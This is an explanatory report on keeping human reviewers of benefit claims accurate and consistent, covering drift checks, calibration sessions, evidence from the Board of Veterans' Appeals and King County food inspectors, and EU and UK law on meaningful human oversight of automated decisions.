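Suppose one reviewer in ten has drifted, so the prior odds of drift are 1 to 9. If the expert is always right, a reviewer who decides 400 claims a month gets about 40 more of them wrong when agreement with the expert falls from 90% to 80%. The agency estimates that a wrong hold costs £50, a wrong payment £150, and a needless intervention £600 in staff time and damaged trust.

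If all the extra mistakes are wrong holds, another month of drift costs £2,000. The likelihood ratio must exceed 9 × 600 / 2,000 = 2.7, so the agency should act at nine disagreements. If they are all wrong payments instead, the month costs £6,000. The ratio then only has to exceed 0.9, so the agency should act at eight disagreements, the 85% limit.

Tripling the harm therefore moves the limit by only one claim, because each further disagreement more than doubles the likelihood ratio. Nobody can say exactly how much it harms a cleaner to go without her rent for three weeks, but the agency needs only a rough estimate. It should make a separate estimate for each kind of mistake, because a single agreement rate gives equal weight to a wrong hold and a wrong payment.

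### Matching the response to the problem

After a breach, a second expert should first review the disputed files, because the breach alone doesn't show whether the reviewer or the first expert was wrong. If the reviewer was right about most of them, the problem is with the first expert. If not, the response should depend on the pattern of the disputes.

| What the re-scoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
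| A single warning | Take the next sample early |
| A breach, with disputes across many types of claim | Go through the disputed files with the reviewer |
| Another breach after feedback | Have a colleague review her decisions before they take effect |
| Disputes mostly in one type of claim | Stop giving her that type until she has practised on past cases |
| Several reviewers disputing the same type of claim | Rewrite the rule |

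In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a US federal body that advises on administrative procedure, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) recommend giving feedback quickly and covering good decisions as well as bad ones. A reviewer who hears about a claim months later may have forgotten it and have to reread the file to learn from the feedback. They also recommend giving feedback to support staff, who may have made the original mistake.

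Rewriting the rule is the right response more often than a manager might expect. When staff at the US Social Security Administration kept making the same errors, the agency found that some of its policies were ambiguous. According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, clarifying them made decisions more accurate and consistent. Individual feedback would have been slow, because each person would have had to learn separately what the rule meant.

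The agency should not choose reviewers for extra checks by their hold rates alone. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration reviewed more decisions by judges who were especially inclined to allow benefits. The programme led to lawsuits and a political backlash that ended it. If the benefits agency checked only reviewers who pay many claims, its staff could reasonably conclude that it wanted more holds.

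Improvement after feedback is weak evidence that the feedback worked. A reviewer whose true agreement rate is still 90% and who fails by bad luck has an 88% chance of passing the next month's check, whether or not anyone talks to her. A reviewer whose rate is still 80% has a 19% chance of passing, so one good month is weak grounds for ending second review. If the agency instead requires at least 88 agreements in 100 claims, a reviewer at 80% has only a 3% chance of passing, and one who has recovered to 90% has an 80% chance.

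### Reopening past decisions

Correcting a reviewer's standard does not help the people whose claims she has already decided. The agency should consider reopening those decisions when it has good evidence of drift, when the drift was large enough to change outcomes, and when it can still repair the harm.

Suppose a reviewer became stricter and held 30% of claims instead of 20% from the beginning of March until the end of May. She decided 1,200 claims and held 360, of which about 120 would have been paid under her old standard. Because she only became stricter, the agency can leave the 840 payments alone and have colleagues decide the 360 held claims again, blind. At 14 minutes each, this takes 84 hours, compared with 280 for all 1,200. If she had instead become worse at telling claims apart, the payments would need checking too.

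The agency will rarely know exactly when the drift began. A cumulative sum chart can estimate the date, but it is safer to review decisions back to the last check the reviewer clearly passed. Claimants still waiting for money should come first, then those with the smallest income gaps, because wrong holds are most likely where the case for a hold is weakest.

Before reopening all the holds from the period, the agency can have colleagues review a sample of 60, along with 60 from the months before. The earlier sample provides a baseline, because colleagues will overturn some holds even if the reviewer hasn't drifted. A full reopening makes sense if they overturn clearly more of the later holds than the earlier ones.

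If the agency waited for claimants to appeal, it would miss many of the people affected. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that many claimants with a good case never appeal, because they have no lawyer or find it too costly. If the reviewer had become too lenient, nobody would appeal against the mistaken payments, and the agency would have to find them itself. It would also have to consider whether to recover the money, since taking back what people had already spent on rent may do more harm than the original mistake.

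Time limits on correcting decisions affect how often the agency needs to check. The Social Security Administration reviews some decisions before it starts paying benefits, and can correct them within 60 days of issuing them. Under a similar limit, a monthly check would usually leave time to act, but a quarterly check would come too late for claims decided in the first weeks of the quarter. That may be one reason to check monthly and accept more false alarms.

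### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether a large programme of checks improves decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its judges hear American veterans' appeals against decisions on disability compensation and other benefits. A veteran who loses there can go to a court, which may reverse the Board's decision or "remand" the case (send it back for more work).

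*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. During that time, full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10% of the judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

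Because the Board chose which drafts to review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases. The estimates were precise, so the study had enough cases to detect a worthwhile effect.

If judges wrote every draft more carefully because reviewers might see it, the comparison would not show that benefit, since reviewed and unreviewed cases would both have improved. But the programme was also meant to correct the particular drafts that attorneys read, and the results are strong evidence that it failed to do so in any way that mattered to the court.

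One reason is that the attorneys recorded few errors. Two of the researchers report in a SIEPR opinion article, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, that the programme found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. The other reason is the Board's accuracy target. The Board calculated an accuracy rate from the attorneys' error counts and reported it to Congress. An attorney who wrote up an error gave the judge a chance to correct it, but also lowered the rate. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy measure conflicted with correcting errors.

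Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) puts the reported accuracy rate at 91 to 95% for more than a decade. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had found free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. The low appeal rate partly reconciles these figures. The Board has since said that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal 8% and the court remands three-quarters of those, it remands only 6% of all decisions. But this calculation assumes that every unappealed decision was correct, which is unlikely. The one-sixth figure is better evidence of leniency, because the attorneys and the court were judging the same decisions.

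David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and told Stanford News that he came to suspect its work was not helping veterans. His inside knowledge is valuable, but he was judging a programme he had come to distrust. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

The accuracy measure had once been stricter. In 2002, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* criticised it for counting mistakes, such as formatting errors, that would never lead to a reversal or remand. By 2005, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the Board had stopped counting errors of that kind. The change was sensible, but it made the definition of an error depend on attorneys' predictions about the court, and those predictions turned out to be far too optimistic.

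### What GAO found later

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO's testimony to a congressional committee, reported that the Board's attorneys still reviewed a random sample of drafts each month but counted only errors they considered "undebatable". A majority of the team and its chief had to agree on an error before the judge heard about it. The judge could then ignore it, and the Board did not record whether anyone had corrected the draft. Over three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

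Board officials objected that most remands come from agreements between the parties rather than a judge's ruling, and often have nothing to do with the quality of the decision. This is a fair criticism of the remand rate as a measure, but court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involve an acknowledged error or a need for more information. The Board had not analysed the causes of its remands.

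The Board had set a target of 92% accuracy for 2022. Under its newer appeals system, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, which gives 91.9%. If they had called two of those drafts debatable instead, the Board would have met its target. The Board estimates that the annual figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is much larger than the amount by which it missed the target.

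A single official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page that tracks the Board's progress, reports that the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024 and renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate". Judges now state whether they will correct each error, and officials say most agree to. This is an improvement, although judges may not correct every error they say they will.

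The Board has refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying that such a study could threaten their independence. As of March 2025, GAO still wanted the Board to conduct one. The Board could measure differences without requiring judges to remove them, but judges may reasonably fear that a published measure would soon become a target.

### When a threshold becomes a target

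The benefits agency could easily make the Board's mistake. Suppose its managers promise the minister that every reviewer will stay above 85%. The expert who re-scores the claims then knows that an eighth disagreement will embarrass the agency, and can easily dismiss a £60 gap as a borderline call.

If the expert excuses one disagreement in four, a reviewer whose true agreement rate is 80% appears to have a rate of 85%, and her chance of failing in a given month drops from 81% to 48%. This can happen without anyone lying. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that pressure to raise accuracy figures may lead quality reviewers to relax their standards, and they cite an agency where the standard weakened without any formal change.

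Reviewers can also raise their scores without making better decisions. They can ask a colleague how the expert usually decides, pass difficult claims to someone else, or confirm every recommendation if they expect the expert to do the same. A target that covers only some of the work may shift mistakes to the work it leaves out. At the Board, output rose by 62% between 2017 and 2018 while the reported accuracy rate was still 94%. One judge told the researchers that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years.

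The agency can reduce these pressures by separating the people who look for disagreements from those who answer for the agreement rate. It can count a corrected claim as a success for the programme, not only as a mark against the reviewer. It should also define in writing what counts as a disagreement and keep every disputed file, including those the expert excused, so an outsider can recount the disagreements.

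The experts also need to be checked. The agency can give two of them the same claims without telling them, or include some claims with known mistakes. It can also compare the results with appeals, as Ho, Marcus and Ray advise. If claimants win as often against decisions that passed the check as against unchecked decisions, a high agreement rate does not justify leaving the standard unchanged.

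## Running calibration sessions, and the evidence on whether they work

When several of the benefits agency's reviewers keep disagreeing about the same type of claim, giving each of them separate feedback won't settle how such claims should be decided. In a calibration session, the reviewers decide the same claims independently and then compare their reasons. Researchers have tested such sessions since at least 1980, mostly on people who mark clinical exams, with mixed results.

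### From a disputed claim to a written outcome

Suppose the six reviewers meet once a month for 90 minutes to go through eight past claims. The organiser and the reviewers would follow these steps:

1. The organiser picks claims near the boundary, mostly ones that produced a dispute in blind re-scoring, and removes the earlier decisions.
2. Before the meeting, each reviewer decides all eight alone. She writes down her decision, the fact that settled it, and how close she came to deciding the other way.
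3. The organiser reveals all six decisions on a claim at the same moment.
4. The reviewers explain their reasons, starting with the most junior.
5. The organiser writes down what the team settled and sends it to everyone who decides claims.

In the case of the cleaner with the late overtime, four reviewers pay the claim and two hold it. One of the two says she overlooked the payslip that explains most of the gap, so she made a mistake of fact and the team has nothing to debate. The other read the payslip and still thinks that an unexplained £60 leaves reasonable doubt. Only this second reviewer disagrees about the boundary, which the agency could not have learned from the four-to-two count.

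The written decisions keep reviewers from adjusting their answers to what they hear, and may also make them think harder. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Edwards and colleagues in which 16 examiners watched and scored a recorded exam performance. Examiners who knew the expert panel's score before they watched seemed less engaged.

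A discussion can end in a ruling on the case, a clearer rule, or an agreed range within which either decision is acceptable. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017) gives examples from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Food inspectors there studied a rule that lets restaurants keep some food out of the fridge for up to four hours. For each part of the rule, they asked what the key point was and how much discretion, if any, it left the inspector. Then they applied the rule to invented kitchens.

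In one of these, a school put canned beans on an unrefrigerated salad bar at 11 and threw out the leftovers at noon. The cans had been stored at room temperature, and the rule requires food to start cold or hot, so inspectors had to mark a violation. In another, a restaurant marked its cooked meats with the right discard time but couldn't find its written procedures. If inspectors had not found the restaurant using the method before, they could pass it and require the procedures by the next visit.

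The agency's team might rule that the cleaner's claim should be paid. If it also wants to rule that a gap of less than £75 in a single month never justifies a hold, the policy owner should approve that, because it changes what the rule means for every claimant.

If each reviewer spends 14 minutes on each of eight claims and 90 minutes in a meeting, calibration takes a team of six about 20 hours a month, or about 40 hours per reviewer a year. The increase was similar in King County, where, according to Elias, peer review raised the time an inspector spent on professional development from 145 to 189 hours a year, an increase of about 2% of working time.

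### Borderline claims and frame-of-reference training

A session that used random claims would waste most of this time. Suppose two reviewers disagree on 40% of borderline claims but only 8.5% of all claims. There is a 41% chance that they would agree on all ten claims in a random sample, compared with less than 1% for ten borderline claims, where they can expect four disagreements on average.

People also judge borderline cases least accurately. In one study that Thampy and colleagues cover, 80 examiners scored videos of excellent and borderline students, and were more accurate on the excellent ones. In another, six raters in Tanzania recognised poor and excellent performances more reliably than average ones.

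The most common method of training people on such cases is frame-of-reference training. Everyone rates the same examples, which cover several levels of quality. The trainer then reveals reference ratings and leads a discussion of why each example deserves its rating, so that people share an idea of what a barely adequate performance looks like, for example. This goes further than performance dimension training, which only clarifies what each criterion covers. Rater error training warns people about common errors of judgement, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and remember what they see.

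At the agency, performance dimension training would explain what counts as an income gap. Frame-of-reference training would have reviewers decide four claims with gaps ranging from trivial to alarming, then show them where two experts drew the line and why. Including the clear claims at either end gives reviewers something to compare the disputed ones with.

The reasons given for a score matter. When the 16 examiners learned that their scores differed from the panel's, some moved towards the panel's score and others dismissed it, particularly if they found the panel's reasons unconvincing.

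The organiser picks claims for their difficulty, so the agreement rate within a session does not show how often reviewers agree in ordinary work. A later rise in agreement on the same claims also does not show that the session helped. Suppose two reviewers decide one type of claim as if by tossing a coin. They disagree on half of those claims, and the organiser collects the disputed half. If the reviewers decided these again without any session, they would agree on half of them. To measure the session's effect, the agency needs new claims and, ideally, a group of reviewers who did not attend.

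### The King County trial

King County's inspectors usually work alone. Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, told *Stanford Lawyer* that when inspectors marked violations at a restaurant they had not visited before, they often heard that the last inspector hadn't done it that way. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial in which she and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tested a remedy.

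Half of the inspection staff were randomly assigned to peer review. For 16 weeks, each inspector in this group spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, outside both inspectors' usual areas. The two took turns leading, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The peer-review group also met weekly to work through the parts of the health code that had caused the most confusion. The other half of the staff carried on as before.

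*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors examining the same kitchen at the same time disagreed in nearly 60% of inspections, and that they cited major items of the code differently even when they agreed about the risks. The 60% figure shouldn't be compared with a reviewer's disagreement rate on single claims, because an inspection involves many decisions. If inspectors judged 20 items on each visit and had an independent 4.5% chance of disagreeing on each, they would differ on at least one item in about 60% of visits.

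Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review caused inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. Ho and Elias wrote in the *Boston Review* that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors shrank.

The evidence for the rise in violations is stronger than the evidence that inspectors became more consistent. Ho had 28,000 inspections, enough to measure average citations well, but measuring the spread between inspectors requires many inspectors, and each group contained only half of one county's staff. Ho wrote in his article that variability "appeared to decrease", but he and Elias left out "appeared" in their accounts.

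Some of the rise probably reflects better inspection. Three inspectors said they had learned from Ray Solis, a colleague with 18 years' experience, to ask deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A slicer that looks clean can still be dirty inside, and one such slicer had contributed to a salmonella outbreak a year earlier. In signal detection theory, learning this check raises an inspector's d′, while starting to write up faults she used to mention only in conversation lowers her threshold for recording a violation. Both changes raise the violation count, and the trial had no reference inspections to separate them.

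Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* finds the same limitation in experiments on peer review. The experiments provide clearer evidence that interventions change what reviewers do than that they improve reviewers' judgment.

The trial also tested three changes at once. Inspectors worked in pairs, attended weekly meetings and received new guidance on difficult parts of the code, and all three may have contributed to the result. The agency's monthly session resembles the meetings, but its reviewers don't spend a day watching a colleague work. The agency could add something similar by having two reviewers take turns working through a claim aloud, after each has recorded her own decision.

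Peer review narrowed the differences between inspectors, but Ho and Elias say that substantial variability remained. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, shows that King County's inspectors differed in how strict they were in general and in how strict they were with Asian restaurants in particular. The second kind of difference, a form of pattern noise, was smaller among inspectors in peer review, though Ho calls this evidence only suggestive.

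When the county began to display ratings at restaurants in 2017, it adjusted statistically for the remaining differences between inspectors. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (Ashwood, Elias and Ho, 2021) describes how the county ranked each restaurant against others in the same inspector's area, so that a strict inspector would not lower the ratings of a whole neighbourhood. This works for a ranking, but a benefits agency can't correct for a strict reviewer by paying a held claim a little more.

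Ho and Elias report that inspectors cited fewer critical violations after public ratings began, while independent contractors found no appreciable change in kitchen risks. They conclude that the ratings had made inspectors more lenient. By then all staff were doing peer review every month or two, so regular calibration was not enough to protect the standard from outside pressure.

Staff told the organisers that they enjoyed the work more and felt less alone. Managers had worried that inspectors would resent being judged by colleagues, and one inspector had described an earlier standardisation exercise as "torture". The organisers chose which comments to publish, but the county extended the scheme to everyone, which suggests that the enthusiasm was real.

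*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviewed ways to make officials' decisions more consistent and found limited evidence that ongoing methods such as peer review work better than later audits and appeals. The failure of quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals is consistent with that finding.

### Twenty studies of clinical examiners

Most other evidence comes from exams in which an examiner scores medical students and other trainees as they perform a clinical task. Thampy and colleagues found 20 studies on preparing these examiners. Nearly all the calibration attempts used frame-of-reference training. Some studies reported modest gains in accuracy or agreement, others found little change, and several found that examiners became stricter.

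The table gives five of the studies, led by Newble, Preusche, Weitz, Watari and Yeates.

| Study | Training | Scoring took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble (1980) | 30 minutes or two and a half hours | Two months later | No significant gain in agreement |
| Preusche (2012) | Three-hour workshop | A week later | More varied scores and more fails than untrained examiners |
| Weitz (2014) | 90 minutes, with four videos | Four days later | No measurable gain in accuracy, stricter scores |
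| Watari (2023) | Two 90-minute online discussions | After training and a month later | More accurate than the control group both times |
| Yeates (2026) | 35 minutes, with two videos | Immediately | No overall gain, but better scores for borderline performances |

Longer training did not reliably produce better results. The studies differ too much to support much more than that conclusion, and several are very small. Newble divided 18 examiners among three groups, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Thampy and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether training failed or the research was too weak to detect its benefits.

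Yeates and colleagues ran the largest and best-designed trial, randomly assigning 171 assessors from 12 medical schools to a calibration session or a control group. Those in the session watched an excellent student and a borderline student each discuss asthma treatment with a patient, then received the benchmark scores with explanations and talked them over. Both groups then scored two new performances on the same task, one borderline and one good, without knowing which was which.

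The session made no difference overall, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and reduced variation among the examiners whose scores were furthest from the rest. Thampy and colleagues suggest that calibration may be most useful near the pass mark, where examiners are least sure.

This is plausible and fits the case for borderline claims, but the trial supports it less firmly than it first appears. The two improvements were secondary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find an improvement by luck. The training videos included a borderline student but no merely good one, so examiners may have scored the borderline performance better because they had just seen a similar one. If so, a session on "good" performances would have helped with those instead. In that case, the agency should choose examples that resemble the claims its reviewers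 get wrong.

In Watari's study, the 18 or so physical therapists who received training became more accurate on average, but those who were already accurate did not improve. A session for all six reviewers may therefore do little for the four who are already accurate, although their explanations may help the other two.

### How a session can go wrong

**The most senior reviewer can sway the group.** Suppose six reviewers assess the same 100 claims, and the correct number to hold is 20. Five of them hold 20 each, and the most experienced holds 30. She argues confidently, and after the session all six hold 30. Agreement is now perfect, but the mean squared error in their hold counts has risen from about 17 to 100. Having reviewers write down their decisions and reveal them at the same time makes it harder for her to sway the others before they commit. According to the Healthy Food Policy Project,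 King County also included supervisors in its random assignment so that they learned alongside the people they supervised.

**Reviewers learn the answer without the reason.** After discussing the cleaner's claim, everyone may pay claims with a £60 gap. The organiser can test for this with two new claims, one with a £200 gap fully explained by a late overtime payment and one with an unexplained £60 gap that recurs every month. A reviewer who understood the reason will pay the first and look harder at the second, but one who remembers only the number may do the opposite.

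Thampy and colleagues see this as an unresolved question about what calibration is for. Organisers may want people to give the same scores or to reason in the same way, and nearly all the studies measured only scores. The agency needs both, because claimants deserve the same result from any reviewer, and only shared reasons will help reviewers agree on a claim unlike any they have discussed.

**The benefit may not last.** Newble's examiners showed no benefit two months after training, and Weitz's showed none after four days. Neither study tested for a benefit straight after training, so it may have faded or never existed. Thampy and colleagues count two studies in which an improvement lasted for a month, but only Watari's clearly shows this. The other tested nine dental raters at the end of a month of weekly sessions, not a month afterwards. None of the 20 studies examined refresher training,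 even though many institutions require it. They therefore provide no evidence on whether the agency should meet monthly or quarterly, and its own hidden repeats would be a better guide.

When people settle hard cases together, their standards can shift together, which is called consensual drift. In four of the 20 studies, trained examiners scored more strictly. After a three-day programme, the raters in Tanzania often marked excellent performances as average. Greater strictness is an improvement if people were too lenient before, but Weitz's examiners became stricter without becoming measurably more accurate.

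If a session had the same effect on the agency's holds as peer review had on King County's citations, the team's 480 holds a month would rise to about 566. Each month, 86 more claimants would wait for their money, and agreement within the team would not show whether those extra holds were justified. The agency should therefore re-score some anchor claims shortly before and after a session, using claims that the team did not discuss.

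A team of six reviewers can rarely prove that a calibration session worked. The agency could train three reviewers in March and the other three in June, and compare the two groups in the months between. If each reviewer had 64 re-scored claims, each group would have 192. If the untrained reviewers departed from the reference on 12% of claims and the trained ones on 8%, the four-point difference would have a margin of error of six points. To get a clear answer, the agency would have to combine results from several rounds or pool them with other agencies.

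### Criteria that change as people use them

A session can also change the standard for good reasons. Suppose a team discussing claims from delivery-app workers starts by comparing declared and recorded earnings month by month. After a dozen claims, the reviewers notice that the apps often pay for the last week of one month at the start of the next, so a gap in March is offset in April. They decide to look at two months together. This criterion is better than the first, and they could hardly have written it before seeing the claims.

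In 2024, Shankar and colleagues studied people grading the output of language models and described what they called "criteria drift": people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Similarly, the examiners whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed in 2025 remained unsure what to expect of students until they had seen examples.

Because of criteria drift, the team decided its first delivery workers' claims by a criterion it no longer uses. It should write down the new criterion with a date, revisit the earlier claims in the batch, and correct any reference decisions in the anchor set that no longer hold. Otherwise, the next blind re-scoring will show a change in how reviewers decide these claims, and a manager may mistake an improvement for reviewer drift.

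A reviewer who has gradually become stricter can always attribute the change to experience, so a team can mistake drift for learning. One way to test this is to ask her to write down the new criterion before she sees the next batch of claims, and have a colleague apply it to the same batch. If the colleague reaches the same decisions, others can apply the criterion and the team can debate it. If not, the reviewer is probably responding to something she hasn't put into words, and may simply have changed her threshold.

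### Disputes that the rule leaves open

Discussion cannot resolve some disputes. For example, three reviewers hold claims where the only evidence of income is a handwritten note from an employer, and three pay them. All six have read the same note and can explain the other side's view. They still disagree because the rule for holding a claim requires "reasonable doubt about income" and does not specify whether such a note removes that doubt.

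The agency can distinguish an open question from ordinary inconsistency by having the six decide the claim twice, blind, before they discuss it. If each decided by coin toss, all six would repeat their first decision only one time in 64. The same three-to-three split both times therefore suggests that they hold two different views of the rule.

Thampy and colleagues make a similar point about exams. A checklist for a physical examination leaves little room for interpretation, but a doctor can take a patient's history or break bad news in several defensible ways, and some variation between examiners may reflect legitimate professional judgement. They warn that if examiners score more strictly after calibration, they could have moved closer to the standard, or the training could have suppressed that judgement.

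Claimants have a stronger objection to this variation than students do, because a student's result usually combines several examiners' judgements. If the agency accepts both decisions on handwritten notes, a claimant's rent depends on which reviewer opens her file. It is easier to defend accepting a range of ways to check a claim than a range of decisions on whether to pay it.

If the policy's owner cannot answer the question soon, the agency can choose a temporary default. In King County, the inspector passes the restaurant that lacks written procedures, requires the missing document and checks for it on the next visit. The agency could similarly pay claims supported by a handwritten note and ask for a bank statement within 30 days. Until it has an answer, it should report these claims separately in its agreement figures, because a reviewer who disagrees with a colleague about an unsettled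 rule has not failed a check.

### Showing a reviewer her own contradictions

A reviewer can also recalibrate without a meeting, using a program that searches her past decisions for pairs that seem inconsistent. For example, in January she paid a claim with an unexplained gap of £140, and in July she held one with a gap of £60 and no other cause for concern. The program shows her the two files side by side, without the dates, and she says whether she stands by both decisions.

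She may find that one of the decisions was a slip. She may point to something the database doesn't record, such as a convincing phone call from the employer. Or she may realise that she would no longer pay the first claim, and then she and her manager can discuss which standard is right.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this idea in their experiment on apartment prices. After estimating prices, some people reviewed their estimates one by one and others reviewed them in pairs chosen by an algorithm. Those who saw pairs changed their estimates more often, and their revised estimates were more accurate and closer to other people's. Advice from a model that predicted prices had a larger effect, but such a model has to learn from known prices. An algorithm can choose pairs without knowing any right answers, so pairing is better suited to benefits claims.

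The experiment examined how people revised old estimates, so it doesn't show that their next estimates improved. Prices are also easier to compare than claims with a dozen relevant facts. The agency could keep the comparison fair by choosing only pairs in which one claim looks at least as suspicious as the other on every recorded fact and more suspicious on at least one. Nobody would then have to weigh different kinds of facts against each other, such as changes of address against a £60 gap.

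The direction of the contradictions can also reveal drift. The reviewer whose bar fell from 0.84 to 0.52 between January and July went from holding 20% of claims to holding 30%. In each month, about 40 of her 400 claims fall between the two bars, and she paid all of January's and held all of July's. Pairing each of those January claims with each of the July ones gives 1,600 pairs, and in half of them the claim she paid looks riskier than the one she held. All 800 of these contradictions have the payment in January and the hold in July, whereas they would run both ways if she were merely inconsistent.

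(The 800 pairs come from only 80 claims, so they are much weaker evidence than 800 separate contradictions would be.)

Comparing pairs of her decisions from July would not reveal the drift, because by then she is applying her new standard consistently. The method also cannot find a mistake she has made since her first day, because it compares her only with herself.

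## What the law asks of human review, and what records should show

The main European and British laws on human review require reviewers who can disagree with a system and have the authority to act on their disagreement. They do not oblige the benefits agency to run any of the checks described so far. None sets a level of agreement that reviewers must reach or expressly requires an organisation to test whether its reviewers decide consistently. But without any checks, the agency would find it hard to show that its reviewers meet the legal requirement.

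### The EU's AI Act

The agency is British, but a counterpart in the EU would fall under the AI Act of 2024. The Act classes a system as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems, to design them so that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

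Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for some drift checks. An agency that re-scores a March claim in October needs the system's recommendation from seven months earlier. It should keep its logs for longer, but state a purpose and an end date, because data protection law forbids keeping personal data indefinitely.

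Article 14 contains one rule about agreement, which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Deployers normally cannot act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the rule requires agreement on each match rather than an overall agreement rate. If each person independently accepts 10% of false matches, both will accept only 1% of them. But if both trust the system completely, the second person won't catch any false matches that the first missed.

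The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates for providers and deployers as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers must still ensure the people overseeing high-risk systems are competent.

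An agency that already uses a system may have longer to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But public authorities have no permanent exemption, and the original Act gave them until August 2030 to make such systems meet its requirements.

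### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all subject to safeguards.

Having a reviewer click "confirm" may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The *SCHUFA* case (2023) involved a German credit agency that sold lenders scores of how likely people were to repay. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It set no numerical threshold for this. A court might reason in the same way about a benefits system whose recommendations reviewers nearly always follow. But the judges were partly concerned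 that people would lose protection when one company produced the score and another used it, and that problem does not arise when a single agency both produces and uses the recommendations.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules. A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may make many such decisions if they inform the person affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful, but sets no numerical threshold itself.

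Older guidance, from before the 2025 Act, is more direct about reviewers who merely confirm the system's decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes the UK regulator's 2020 guidance that a decision does not escape the rules "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Green adds that, under both this guidance and its European equivalent, decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often.

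A low override rate does not show whether a reviewer is involved, since an accurate system needs few overrides. The agency needs other evidence of her involvement, such as decisions she entered before seeing the system's recommendation.

### Twelve wrong assumptions

EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, describes 12 wrong assumptions that organisations make about automated decisions and the people who oversee them. Two are about the systems, including the belief that they will pass unusual cases to a person. The other ten are about people and how they work with a system, including the beliefs that automation does not influence their judgement, that explanations improve oversight, and that reviewers have the authority to disagree.

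Authority was a problem in Poland, where job centres used a program from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An agreement check in such an office could still show high agreement.

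Another assumption is that reviewers share the aims of the oversight. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that aim. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. Reviewers can therefore be consistent while pursuing the wrong aim.

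The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system. It also suggests having two people judge important cases without seeing each other's decisions, and planting test cases in the work, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. It says standard measures of how well human oversight works are urgently needed, but does not propose a required score.

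### Green's objection, and what agreement data can answer

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. He argues that the policies assume abilities people have not been shown to have. In the research he cites, people often followed wrong recommendations and overrode right ones. Explanations could increase their trust in bad advice, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

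Green also argues that if oversight does not work, a policy that requires it makes a faulty system look safe and leaves a junior employee to take the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to use a system known to be unreliable.

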